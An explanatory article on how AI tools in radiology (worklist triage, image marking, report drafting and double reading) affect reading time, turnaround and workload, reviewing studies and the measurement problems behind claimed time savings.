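# Reading time and throughput pressure when radiologists use AI

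## How a scan is read and signed, and where AI enters

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body to diagnose and treat disease. A radiologist is a doctor who specialises in interpreting those images. They include X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections out of many X-rays, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses magnetic fields and radio waves. For most patients, the radiologist writes a report and another doctor acts on it.

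In the UK, 75% of radiology departments used artificial intelligence (AI) software in this work in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, though a human still signs the report. The figures come from *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, the Royal College of Radiologists' summary of its annual UK census. Departments hope the tools will save time and lighten workloads, but the College found little sign in the same data that they were doing so overall yet.

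### From order to signature

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain, and the doctor suspects a pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. The doctor orders a chest X-ray. *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* describes how the order goes into the radiology information system, the radiology department's scheduling and tracking software, which puts the patient on a list at the scanner. The order also carries the clinical question to a radiologist who has probably never met the patient. UK law requires a human being to judge that any examination using radiation is justified before it takes place.

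A radiographer (in the United States, a technologist) confirms the patient's identity, takes the image, checks that it is good enough to answer the referring doctor's question and sends it to the picture archive, which stores and displays images. The scan then joins the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a report. Radiologists sort and filter this queue by the patient's location, the type of scan, the urgency the referring doctor assigned and when the scan finished, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a consultation draft from 2026. A radiologist on call might select only the CT and MRI scans of emergency patients and inpatients and leave the rest for the morning.

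Reading begins when the radiologist opens the study. A chest X-ray has one or two images to look over, while a CT scan has several series of cross-sections, which the radiologist can scroll through, measure and rebuild in another plane. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) expects someone competent to review every image acquired, including the planning images and the parts of the body that nobody asked about. The radiologist then compares the scan with earlier ones, because a lung shadow that looked the same four years ago means something different from a new one. The College's *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025) therefore recommends that the software fetch earlier images and reports automatically.

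The radiologist composes the report while reading the scan or afterward, usually by dictating to voice recognition software and inserting stock phrases. A typical report has a section of findings and a short conclusion that answers the referring doctor's question. Proofreading matters because a dropped "no" or a "left" for a "right" can reverse the meaning. The radiologist then signs the report, and it goes out. Sometimes a preliminary report goes out earlier to guide urgent care, often from a trainee whose supervisor reads the study again. The time from scan to signed report therefore includes waiting as well as reading, and only some of the intervals that departments record measure how long the radiologist spends working on the study.

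### What the signature certifies

A practitioner who signs a radiology report vouches for having interpreted the scan, as well as for the text. American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must meet the conditions in CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), a manual for hospital inspectors from the agency that runs the programme. The manual requires the signer to be the practitioner "who reads and evaluates the findings of the study". The underlying regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Condition of participation*, is shorter and requires practitioners to sign reports of their own interpretations. It does not specify how much of an interpretation may come from another source before it stops being the practitioner's own.

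In the 2018 edition of its standards, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists held that whoever signs a report is accountable for its content. The 2025 edition adds that a named human author must review, verify and approve anything an AI has contributed, that the report should label AI-contributed material, and that departments should not use an AI-generated format to suggest scrutiny that never happened.

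Several parties rely on the signature. The referring doctor treats the patient based on the signed report, and the patient may read it too. Radiologists who read the patient's next scan will compare it with this one. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, treats the final report as the definitive record of the examination. The College, a US professional society, describes the document as educational guidance, not a legal standard of care. Payers rely on the report too. Medicare pays for an interpretation only if a written report goes into the patient's record, under eCFR's *Conditions for payment*. Its contractors also distinguish an "interpretation and report" from a "review" of the images, as Palmetto GBA's *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020) explains.

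An inspector who wants to confirm all this checks the records for the signature of the person who read the study. The signature identifies the signer, but the inspector needs other evidence to establish how long the signer looked and what they looked at.

### Four places where AI enters

AI can act on the chest X-ray before the radiologist opens it, during the reading, or when the report is written. It can also determine whether a second person reads the X-ray.

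AI enters earliest in triage, which reorders the worklist. The software analyses each new image and moves suspected emergencies up the queue so that they are read sooner. Under US device rules, in the text at FindLaw, a triage tool alerts clinicians but does not mark the image, point to a location or remove any study from the queue. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a review by Kocak and Cuocolo (2026), describes a simulation in which triage cut the average turnaround time for an X-ray with a pneumothorax from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes. Without added safeguards, the longest waits in that simulation could grow, because moving one study up the queue pushes another back. In one live deployment, the average for CT scans that showed a clot in the lung arteries fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes.

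Marking images is the most common use of AI in Britain, where 58% of departments have AI that picks out features of interest. The radiologist sees an outline, a pointer or a score. Each tool covers a fixed list of abnormalities, so a pneumothorax tool will leave a lung tumour unmarked however obvious it is. The College's 2026 draft would have the AI finish before human reading starts, so the radiologist usually first sees the image with the AI's result already attached. For trainees, the College prefers marks that can be switched off, so that trainees form their own opinion first. Some systems instead burn the marks into a copy of the image, where they can't be switched off.

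Drafting goes further, with a language model writing a report that the radiologist edits and signs. Only 11% of UK departments had such a tool in 2025. The closest precedent is a supervisor checking and issuing a trainee's report, which is a different job from writing one's own. The American College of Radiology counts a draft by a technologist or nurse as an interpretation, even if only the radiologist sees it, and holds that such staff should not write one.

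AI can also change how many people read a study. In single reading, the norm for most clinical work, one radiologist interprets the images and signs the report. Many breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two people interpret the images, and have an arbitrator settle disagreements. AI can replace one of the two readers or join them. Kocak and Cuocolo describe a simulation on more than 280,000 mammograms in which the AI served as second reader whenever it agreed with the first human, and a second human read the rest. This removed up to 87% of second human readings. They contrast it with a live programme in which two people still read every mammogram and the AI sent an arbitrator the suspicious ones that both had passed. That programme found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women but did not reduce human reading.

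### Measuring accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a reader, human or machine, separates studies with a given finding from studies without it. Sensitivity is the share of studies with the finding that the reader flags. Specificity is the share of studies without the finding that the reader does not flag. A missed finding is a false negative. A flag on a study without the finding is a false positive, also called a false flag when an AI raises it. Setting a tool to flag more studies generally raises its sensitivity and lowers its specificity.

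Sensitivity and specificity alone are not enough for a radiologist to judge how far to trust a particular flag, which also depends on prevalence, the share of all studies in which the finding is present. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation of radiological devices, reports that BriefCase, a pneumothorax triage tool, was cleared with a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8% on 619 chest X-rays, 139 of which showed a pneumothorax. The table applies these percentages to that test set and to 1,000 X-rays from a hypothetical department where one in a hundred patients has the condition, with counts rounded.

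| | Test set of 619 | 1,000 X-rays at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present | 139 | 10 |
| – flagged by the AI | 131 | 9 |
| – missed (false negatives) | 8 | 1 |
| Pneumothorax absent | 480 | 990 |
| – false flags | 44 | 91 |
| – correctly left alone | 436 | 899 |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 9% |

The tool performs equally well in both columns. Three-quarters of its flags are correct in the test set, but in the hypothetical department a radiologist dismisses about ten false flags for every true one. The one case the tool misses is among about 900 unflagged X-rays, and only a person who examines those properly will find it.

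Prevalence is also one reason results from experiments may not carry over to hospitals. In a reader experiment, radiologists interpret a fixed set of past studies, for which researchers already know the right answers, to compare accuracy with and without AI. Regulators often expect a "fully crossed" design, in which every reader reads every case, because radiologists differ so much from one another. The sets tend to have a high proportion of cases with disease. In an experiment summarised by Kocak and Cuocolo, Lee and colleagues gave 30 radiologists and residents 120 chest X-rays, half of them with a malignant nodule. In a larger experiment with 61 readers and 360 prostate MRI examinations, AI assistance raised sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%.

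Experiments of this kind isolate the AI's effect on accuracy well, but the readers have no growing queue, no patient depends on their answer, and nobody will hold them to account for a miss. Live practice has all of these pressures but often lacks a reliable record of the truth, since a finding that everyone overlooked goes unrecorded until the patient falls ill or has another scan. Simulations, such as the one on 280,000 mammograms, replay old data through a new workflow and so assume how people would behave in it. In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) found that reports from live use made up a small part of the literature, and they advised treating most published results as evidence that a task is feasible.

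### The argument and its rival

The worry about AI and the signed report is an argument in five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI changes the time that each study takes.
2. Where it saves time, more studies absorb the saving.
3. With less time for each study, radiologists check less.
4. Radiologists under time pressure lean more heavily on the AI's output.
5. Being answerable for the report does not prevent this.
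6. So the signature can stop being a real check on the AI.

The first premise doesn't specify whether AI shortens or lengthens the work. In a 2024 European survey that Kocak and Cuocolo cite, 47.2% of respondents expected AI to increase their total reporting workload. If AI does lengthen the work and the volume of studies stays high, radiologists would still face time pressure, but for a different reason. The second premise is that the time budget, the available reading hours divided by the number of studies to be read, will shrink. This depends more on managers, payers and rising demand than on software.

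"Checking" includes searching the images independently of the AI's marks, opening the earlier scans, and comparing a draft sentence with the image, all of which a hurried reader could skip. The fourth premise adds automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated output when it is wrong. This is a separate claim because a radiologist could search less and still distrust the AI. The professional standards are relevant to the fifth premise because they depend on a named person who is responsible for the result.

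The conclusion is only about what can happen, and it holds even when the AI is accurate. A radiologist who approves everything a very accurate tool produces will sign mostly correct reports. Patients lose protection only in the studies the tool gets wrong, where a substantive review would probably have changed the report. Those studies are rare when the tool is accurate, so a department could go a long time without noticing the loss.

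Many radiologists instead see AI as a way to take over routine work and free their attention for the studies that need it. In fieldwork described by Kocak and Cuocolo, Zając and colleagues observed radiologists at nine sites in Denmark and Kenya and interviewed 18 of them. Participants imagined AI that would filter out normal X-rays for junior colleagues to verify, while senior radiologists concentrated on the difficult ones. These were hopes for future systems, not results, but the different ways people and AI make errors give them some support. People tend to err through fatigue, distraction or a lapse of perception, while AI errs when an image is unlike its training data or when the answer depends on context it lacks. Because these errors only partly overlap, a well-designed division of labour could catch more than either would alone.

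Defenders of AI tools think radiologists can safely spend less time on some studies, provided they are the right ones. The disagreement is sharpest over studies the AI marks as normal. Defenders think a brief look is enough for these. Critics respond that these studies include the ones where the AI has missed something, and nothing on the screen prompts a busy reader to slow down.

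## What counts as reading time and how it is measured

The argument's first premise, that AI changes the time each study takes, depends on which stretch of time a researcher measures. In the example of the patient with the suspected pneumothorax, the radiographer finishes the X-ray at 10:00, and it waits in the worklist until a radiologist opens it at 10:40. The radiologist looks at it for two minutes, spends two more dictating and correcting the report, and signs at 10:44. The turnaround time, from scan to report, is 44 minutes. The documentation time, from opening the report to signing it, is about four minutes if the report opens along with the image. The reading time, spent viewing and interpreting the image, is at least two minutes and perhaps more, since many radiologists look and dictate at once. A tool that moved the X-ray to the front of the queue could therefore cut the turnaround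 by 40 minutes without changing the reading time, while halving the reading time would barely change the turnaround.

Researchers end turnaround time at different points. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, measure it to the first preliminary report. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, a systematic review of AI in live clinical use, measure it to the final report. Researchers also label the same interval differently. At a Swiss hospital, Schmuelling and colleagues recorded an interval for CT scans that showed a clot in the lung arteries. It averaged 85.5 minutes before the hospital introduced a triage tool and 78.5 minutes afterward. Thompson and colleagues cite the seven-minute difference as a change in turnaround time, while Wenderott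 and colleagues list the interval as reading time. But an interval that averages 85 minutes, with a standard deviation of more than four and a half hours, cannot consist mainly of time spent looking at images.

Throughput, the number of studies a radiologist or department reports in a given period, is a poor guide to reading speed. A department that keeps up with its queue reports as many studies as arrive, however quickly its radiologists read. If they read faster, they have time to spare, but throughput rises only if more studies arrive or the department reduces a backlog. Longer shifts also raise throughput, even if reading speed stays the same.

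Papers on breast screening often count workload in reads, meaning the number of times a person interprets a mammogram. AI can reduce reads by a much larger percentage than it reduces hours. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), a simulation on 275,900 mammograms, AI replaced the second human reader, but the share of cases that went to an arbitrator rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. For every 100 women, the old workflow needed 200 reads and 3.3 arbitrations, and the new one needed 100 reads and 12.3 arbitrations. If an arbitration takes as long as an ordinary read, the workload falls by 44.8%. If it takes four times as long, which the paper treats as the upper limit, the workload falls by 30.0%. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, lists several other workflows in which AI halved the initial reads,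 while the change in arbitrations ranged from a 21% fall to a 305% rise.

None of these measures captures effort, and a radiologist could finish sooner but still find the work harder. Bang (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed papers that used validated questionnaires on mental workload and burnout. For imaging AI, the results were mixed or showed a heavier workload, but Bang rated the certainty of that evidence as very low.

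### Stopwatches, logs and timestamps

A stopwatch gives the closest measure of reading time because the person using it can pause it for interruptions such as phone calls. Yacoub and colleagues, whose paper is in the review by Wenderott and colleagues, had radiologists time themselves on CT scans. Their times averaged 7 minutes 1 second without AI and 5 minutes 28 seconds with it. But radiologists who time themselves know that someone will look at their times and whether the AI is on, which could affect how fast they read. The method is also more practical for a few hundred scans than for a few thousand. Other researchers in the review used surveys, and in 17 papers the authors did not explain how they measured time.

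Image-viewing software can log when a radiologist opens and leaves a study, so researchers can time thousands of studies automatically. But the log doesn't show whether the radiologist was looking at the screen, and a few long intervals can greatly raise the mean. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in a German programme, examinations the AI had tagged as normal took a median of 16 seconds to read but a mean of 39. The researchers could time readings only in the group that used AI, so they could not compare them with readings done without it.

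Timestamps in hospital records are even easier to collect, but they contain errors. In the data used by Thompson and colleagues, staff typed in the time each CT scan ended, while software recorded when the report was complete. They had to discard 5,327 of 16,579 scans, almost a third, because the report appeared to precede the end of the scan. This would not have removed scans where a late entry only shortened the interval, for example from 40 minutes to 15.

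If records show only when a radiologist closed each study, researchers can estimate reading time from the gaps between closures. Thompson and colleagues found that these gaps averaged 12.1 minutes for chest CT scans with a clot, 11.4 minutes for those without one and 6.1 minutes for other types of study. They included only residents (trainee radiologists), because senior staff spend part of the day on tasks away from the images, and they excluded gaps of more than an hour and days with fewer than 30 cases. These filters remove lunch breaks, but a 20-minute phone call still counts as reading time. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Reporting*, a preprint about a single radiologist, uses the same method to compare periods almost two years apart. Any change in that person's interruptions or schedule would look like a change in reading speed.

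Batch signing can make the method fail. Suppose a radiologist reads eight scans between 9:00 and 10:20, then signs all eight within a minute. The true average is ten minutes per scan, but the signatures show one gap of 80 minutes and seven gaps of a few seconds. A one-hour limit removes the long gap, and the average drops to seconds. Without the limit, the average is about right, but the method assigns all 80 minutes to the scan signed first.

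When a resident drafts a report and a supervisor signs it, the reading time is split between two people. The resident may spend fifteen minutes on the report and the supervisor two. If researchers time only the supervisor, a department that takes on more residents will seem to have become faster. The turnaround interval in the paper by Thompson and colleagues ends before the supervisor's second reading, so it leaves out that part of the work.

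Reading times are also hard to compare when radiologists choose when to use the AI. If they use it for difficult scans, the scans read with AI will take longer whatever the tool's effect. If they use it only when they have time to spare, the comparison mixes the tool's effect with that of a lighter workload. In a study by Mueller and colleagues, included in the review by Wenderott and colleagues, the radiologists made this choice, and both the resident and the consultant were slightly slower with AI, though not by a statistically significant amount. A sounder design compares all scans read while the tool was available with all scans read while it was not. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (2023) did roughly this for 18,680 chest X-rays. Eleven radiologists had the AI's results for two months and worked without them for two, and the average reading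 time was 13.3 seconds with the results and 14.8 without.

### When the mix of studies changes

Average reading time across all studies can fall even if radiologists read no type of study faster. The table shows a hypothetical department that reads 1,000 studies before it installs an AI tool and 1,000 after. Between the two periods, a new clinic starts sending it additional chest X-rays, and another hospital takes over half of its CT scans.

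| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 2 minutes each | 600 | 800 |
| CT scans, 12 minutes each | 400 | 200 |
| Total reading time | 100 hours | 67 hours |
| Average per study | 6.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

The average has fallen by a third, although the tool has had no effect on reading times. Even if it had slowed every reading by 10%, the average would be 4.4 minutes, which would still look like a large saving. The department could measure the tool's effect by comparing times for X-rays and CT scans separately, or by applying the new times to the old mix of 600 and 400. With the 10% slowdown, the second method gives an average of 6.6 minutes, up from the original 6.

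The average can also mislead in the opposite direction. If AI took 300 of the original 600 X-rays off the list, so that nobody read them, the average for the remaining 700 studies would rise from 6.0 to 7.7 minutes, even though total reading time would fall from 100 hours to 90. A manager who looked only at minutes per study would conclude that the tool had slowed reading down.

A change in the mix of X-rays probably does not explain the chest X-ray result above. The paper gives separate average reading times for X-rays on which the AI found something and those on which it found nothing. These averages imply that the AI found nothing on about 68% of X-rays, both when radiologists used it and when they did not.

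### How triage shortens the wait

The difference between turnaround and reading time is clearest in triage. Thompson and colleagues, from the US Food and Drug Administration and the University of Chicago, studied turnaround at a hospital before and after it began using a version of BriefCase designed to detect pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. During working hours, the average turnaround for scans with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

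The researchers explain the contrast with a model of the queue. A new study of any type arrived every 2.17 minutes in working hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times. Reading one took about 6.2 minutes on average, and the model assumes that three radiologists were on duty. Reading would therefore occupy them for about 95% of working hours and 64% of the remaining time. Waits grow steeply as a queue nears its capacity. The standard formula for a queue with three servers gives an average wait of about 35 minutes at the busier rate and between two and three minutes at the quieter one. A tool that sends a scan to the front can save most of that wait, so it can save far more time during working hours. The model predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times, while the savings in the hospital's records were 22.2 and 2.8 minutes.

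The researchers estimated reading times from the period before AI and assumed in their model that they stayed the same. The paper therefore shows that triage can shorten turnaround without faster reading, but it does not establish what happened to reading time at this hospital. In the model, triage saves time for flagged patients by moving their studies ahead of others in the queue. Only about one study in 200 would have moved ahead, so each of the others would have waited roughly ten seconds longer on average. Adding a fourth radiologist would have removed the queue and, with it, almost all of the benefit. Almost all of the benefit would also have disappeared if the tool had flagged every scan.

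The period with AI ran from around December 2019 to April 2022 and largely coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, which weakens the comparison. The change appeared in working hours and not at night, as the model predicted, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

Two papers in the review by Wenderott and colleagues measured reading time as well as waiting time. Batra and colleagues, who reported the 12-minute fall in turnaround mentioned in the previous section, found that reading time for the same kind of scan barely changed, from 26.5 to 26.3 minutes. For CT scans with bleeding in the skull, O'Neill and colleagues found that the median wait fell from 15.8 to 12.0 minutes, while the median reading time rose from 4.8 to 6.2 minutes, though the rise was not statistically significant. Quicker reports benefit patients with a clot or a bleed, but they give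 the radiologist no extra time to check anything.

### Two reviews that seem to disagree

In autumn 2024, one journal published two reviews that reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether AI saves time. One was by Wenderott and colleagues. The other, *Impact of human and artificial intelligence collaboration on workload reduction* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), pooled results for concurrent AI, where the radiologist sees the output while reading.

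| | Chen and colleagues | Wenderott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 36 | 48, of which 33 timed tasks |
| What they looked for | Reading time or number of reads, before and after AI | Time, workflow and workload in real clinical settings |
| Main result | Reading time 27.2% lower with concurrent AI (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 36.2%) | Reductions in 22 of the 33 papers, 13 of them statistically significant |
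| Pooled results on time | A significant reduction | No significant effect in three analyses that covered 12 papers |

Chen and colleagues also found that the number of reads fell by 44.5% when AI served as second reader and by 61.7% when it screened the images first. Both figures measure the change in the number of reads, so they cannot be added to the 27.2% or compared with a number of minutes.

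Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different outcomes. Only one of the three analyses by Wenderott and colleagues concerns the time clinicians take to read scans. Another covers five papers on AI that points out growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The third covers three papers on the turnaround time of CT scans flagged for bleeding in the skull. Neither of these two analyses is evidence for or against a claim about how fast radiologists read.

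The remaining four papers are on reading CT scans. Their pooled estimate is that reading times were 0.60 standard deviations shorter with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.02 shorter to 0.82 longer, which is compatible with either a large saving or a substantial slowdown.

Part of the width comes from the choice of unit. Chen and colleagues used percentages. Wenderott and colleagues divided each change by the spread of the reading times, which is common practice when papers use different scales. Among the papers in their review, Yacoub and colleagues found a 22% cut in reading time, Diao and colleagues 17%, and a different Chen and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on head CT, 20%. In standard deviations, these similar savings become about 0.6, 0.3 and 2.5. The last figure is so large because the listed spread with AI is one second, which is hard to believe for real reading times.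 In the fourth paper, Mueller and colleagues found that a resident took 18% longer with AI and a consultant 4% longer.

The simple average of those five changes is a cut of about 7%, well short of 27%, so the unit cannot explain the whole gap. The setting may explain some of the rest. Wenderott and colleagues excluded laboratory experiments, which make up much of the wider literature and lack the pressures of live practice. But their review includes a paper by Conant and colleagues in which 24 radiologists read 260 breast scans. That design looks much more like a reader experiment than routine clinical work, and the paper found one of the largest savings, 53%. The CT analysis includes only four papers, and the only slowdown comes from two radiologists, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the setting and how much to chance.

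Both teams warn about the quality of the studies they pooled. Of the 45 non-randomised papers in the review by Wenderott and colleagues, one had a low risk of bias, and more than half of all 48 papers had a definite or potential conflict of interest. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) concludes from this review that the evidence does not conclusively show an improvement in radiologists' efficiency. That is a fair reading, but it does not mean that AI saves no time.

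### What later reviews add

More recent reviews mostly count how many papers found each result. *Curb your enthusiasm* (Dodsworth and Lawrence, 2025), an article for the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, reports that interpretation was faster with AI in 13 of 18 papers. The full review, *Artificial intelligence for diagnostics in radiology practice* (Lawrence, Dodsworth and colleagues, 2025), covered 140 papers and found mixed evidence on wider workflow efficiency. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that efficiency improved in 22 of 31 papers, did not change in seven and declined in two.

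With the 22 of 33 from 2024, that makes three tallies of roughly 70%. They support one another less than they seem to, because the reviews draw on overlapping literature and researchers are more likely to publish successes. A tally also counts a one-second saving the same as a ten-minute saving. According to Dodsworth and Lawrence, most of the papers tested AI in simulated workflows, and few measured anything beyond reading and reporting time.

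Pooling reading times across studies has not become easier since 2024. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was meant to have reporting time as a primary outcome, but few papers measured it, and those that did defined it differently. Even experiments on the same task can find opposite effects. Both readers were slower with AI in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), whereas the average time fell from 179 to 136 seconds in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025). The instructions given to readers also affect how much time AI saves. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026), an experiment on liver CT, found a median saving of eight seconds when radiologists had to report every lesion and one second when they had to report only those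 that might be cancer.

In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 papers and found no group similar enough to pool their results. The efficiency gains they found came mostly from normal exams, so the time a department saves may depend heavily on how many of its exams are normal.

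## AI that marks findings on the images

If AI saves time mostly on normal exams, its marks must affect some parts of a reading more than others. On a chest CT, for example, a tool might outline two possible lung nodules, which are small round spots that are occasionally early cancers. The radiologist searches the whole scan, including for everything the tool does not look for, and decides whether each outline contains a nodule or a blood vessel seen end-on. The radiologist then measures any real nodules, compares them with earlier scans, describes them in the report, and recommends another scan if the patient needs one.

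| Part of the reading | How AI can shorten it | How AI can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the images | The radiologist looks less at areas without marks | The marked copy is one more image to open |
| Checking the marks | – | The radiologist has to accept or dismiss each one |
| Measuring | Software supplies the size and the growth since the last scan | There are more findings to measure |
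| Reporting | Software supplies standard text | There are more findings to describe and follow up |

Radiologists already have to rule out suspicious spots they notice themselves, and with AI they also have to check the ones the tool marks. In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford University's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection and triage tools can slow radiology down in some ways "because we need to track down all of the detections" and sort the true from the false.

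AI can also lead radiologists to spend more of their reading time on suspicious areas without changing the total. In *AI Facilitates Greater Accuracy and Longer Fixation Time on Suspicious Areas*, Hall (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the women had breast cancer. According to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*, the radiologists' gaze rested on 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without it, and it stayed longer on the region containing the lesion. Reading time did not differ measurably.

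### Why false flags matter so much

The effect on a department's average depends on how many studies the tool flags. Suppose it flags a share *f* of all studies, adds *c* seconds to each of those, and saves *s* seconds on each of the others. The average change per study is then

*f* × *c* − (1 − *f*) × *s*

The share of scans flagged is the sum of the true flags (prevalence × sensitivity) and the false flags ((1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)). As with the pneumothorax tool, false flags usually outnumber true ones when the finding is rare. For example, if 2.7% of a service's scans show bleeding in the skull, a tool with a sensitivity of 75.6% and a specificity of 92.1% flags 2.0% of scans correctly and 7.7% falsely, or 9.7% in all. If each flag adds a minute, the radiologist has to save more than six seconds on every unflagged scan to reduce total reading time.

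Raising sensitivity to 100% would hardly change this, because the share of scans flagged would rise only from 9.7% to 10.4%. Raising specificity to 97% would cut that share to 5.0% and reduce the time that must be saved on each unflagged scan to about three seconds.

Prevalence also determines how much of the checking is extra work. In a reader experiment where half the scans show a bleed, nine in ten of this tool's flags would be right, and the radiologist would have had to examine and report most of those bleeds anyway. Such an experiment is therefore little help in estimating how much time radiologists would spend on false flags in a hospital.

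### Head CT scans in a US teleradiology service

These percentages come from a service in which radiologists read scans remotely for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program*, Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) examined 61,704 consecutive head CT scans from January 2023 to February 2024, when the tool was in use. They compared the reading times with those from August 2021 to May 2022, before the service had the tool.

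| Scans | Number | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed, before AI | 49,007 | 505 s | 408 s |
| No bleed, not flagged | 52,281 | 518 s | 413 s |
| No bleed, false flag | 4,464 | 580 s | 487 s |
| Bleed, flagged | 1,192 | 814 s | 750 s |
| Bleed, not flagged | 384 | 863 s | 815 s |

The AI raised almost four false flags for every true one. Overall, scans without a bleed averaged 523 seconds with AI, 18 seconds more than before. The extra time adds up to about 280 hours over 14 months.

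A falsely flagged scan took 62 seconds longer than an unflagged one. False flags affected 7.9% of the scans without a bleed, so they account for about five seconds of the 18-second increase. The other 13 seconds come from scans that the tool did not flag, where the time rose from 505 to 518 seconds.

Even the five seconds may be an overestimate, because the scans that AI flags probably take longer to read with or without it. The team's dataset record, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, lists image artefacts, strokes, calcium deposits and changes after surgery among the causes of false flags, and scans with these features are probably slower to read anyway. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, by Shin and colleagues, reports such a difference for chest X-rays. In the months when radiologists could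 not see the AI's results, they spent 18.4 seconds on X-rays in which the tool had found something and 13.1 seconds on the rest. For head CT, researchers could separate the effect of the flag from that of the scan itself by running the tool on the earlier scans and comparing reading times for those it would have flagged with times for those it did flag.

Several things could explain the other 13 seconds, some of them involving the tool. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian surveyed 65 radiologists in the service for *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026). In written comments, seven complained that the result sometimes arrived late or not at all. A radiologist who waits for a late result, or returns to a scan because of one, loses time even if the tool flagged nothing. About 31% agreed that frequent false flags made them second-guess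 their decisions, and a few mentioned extra consultations with colleagues.

The increase could also have causes unrelated to AI. The two periods were more than seven months apart, so the staff, the software or the patients may have changed. The monthly number of scans without a bleed also seems to have fallen, from about 4,900 to about 4,300 if the counts are complete and include the scans on which the tool failed. Radiologists with a shorter queue have less reason to hurry. On unflagged scans, the median reading time rose by five seconds and the mean by 13, so much of the increase came from unusually long readings. That pattern fits interruptions, consultations or a few more difficult scans better than a small delay on every scan.

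The paper's abstract doesn't show whether the tool saved time on scans with a bleed, because it gives no reading times for them from before the tool was introduced. Scans with flagged bleeds took 49 seconds less to read than those with bleeds the tool missed, but the missed bleeds were probably also harder for a person to see. Del Gaizo and colleagues conclude that the inefficiency may outweigh the benefits where volume is high and bleeds are rare. Only 11% of the radiologists surveyed thought the tool had shortened their readings, while 34% thought the time spent on false flags outweighed its benefits.

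### Slower with marks, or no faster

Unlike a before-and-after comparison, an experiment can rule out the effects of other changes in a hospital. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, Di Noto and colleagues asked two radiologists in Lausanne to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Each read the same 100 MRI scans twice, once with AI and once without, about 40 days apart. For each scan, the researchers chose at random whether the reading with AI came first. An observer timed both readers with a stopwatch.

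With AI, the junior reader's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds and the senior reader's from 89 to 103. Neither became significantly better at finding aneurysms. The junior found 39 of 47 with AI and 37 without, and the senior found 41 both times. The researchers attribute the delay to the extra image readers had to view and to the false marks, which averaged 1.62 per scan. The tool found 35 of the aneurysms, so readers had to dismiss more than four false marks for every true one. If the false marks caused the whole delay, each added about nine seconds.

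The observer stopped the watch when the reader closed the scan and was ready to report, so the timings cover searching and checking but not writing the report. The readers also did not have to measure anything. A tool has the best chance of saving time on measuring and report writing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that checking marks takes time, but weaker evidence that such a tool would lengthen a whole working day.

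Lung nodules need measuring, and AI has saved a lot of time on them in laboratory experiments. A 2024 review, *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, includes one experiment in which the median reading time fell from 160 to 86 seconds and another in which the mean fell from 132 to 98. This saving did not appear in a randomised trial in routine practice, *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*. Hwang, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 911 people having a health check-up in Seoul to a reading with or without AI. Ten chest radiologists took an average of 187 seconds with the tool and 172 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

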